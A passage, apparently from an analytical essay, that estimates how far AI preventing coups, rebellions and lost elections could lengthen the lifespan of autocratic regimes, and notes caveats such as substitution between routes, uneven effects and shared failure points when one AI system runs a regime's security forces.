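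All of these calculations assume that closing one route leaves the risk from the others unchanged. That assumption is unlikely to hold, because people who can't remove a ruler in one way may try another, as when African groups that lost the ability to stage a coup turned to rebellion. If a third of the endings that AI prevented happened by some other route, the average regime's risk of ending would be 3 percent a year instead of 2 percent, and 22 percent of regimes instead of 36 percent would last fifty years.

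Closing off one kind of ending could also close off others. Some rulers accept losing a vote because they fear a revolt or, like Pinochet, can't get other commanders to help them cancel the result. If AI prevented half of all lost elections, in addition to every coup, uprising and rebellion, the share of regimes ending each year would fall to about 1.4 percent, and half of all regimes would last at least fifty years.

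The average also leaves out differences between regimes. Suppose AI reduced the risk by 90 percent in half of all autocracies and by 30 percent in the other half. The average reduction would still be 60 percent, but 47 percent of regimes would last fifty years (78 percent of the first group and 17 percent of the second).

Finally, AI could make a ruler's remaining risks depend on each other. A ruler with an army, a police force and a party can lose the support of one and keep that of the others. If a single AI model ran all three, one flaw or one stolen password could disable them together. Forethought warns that weapons designed by the same AI may share vulnerabilities. We can't use past failure rates to estimate how often this would happen, because no autocracy has yet depended on one system for everything.
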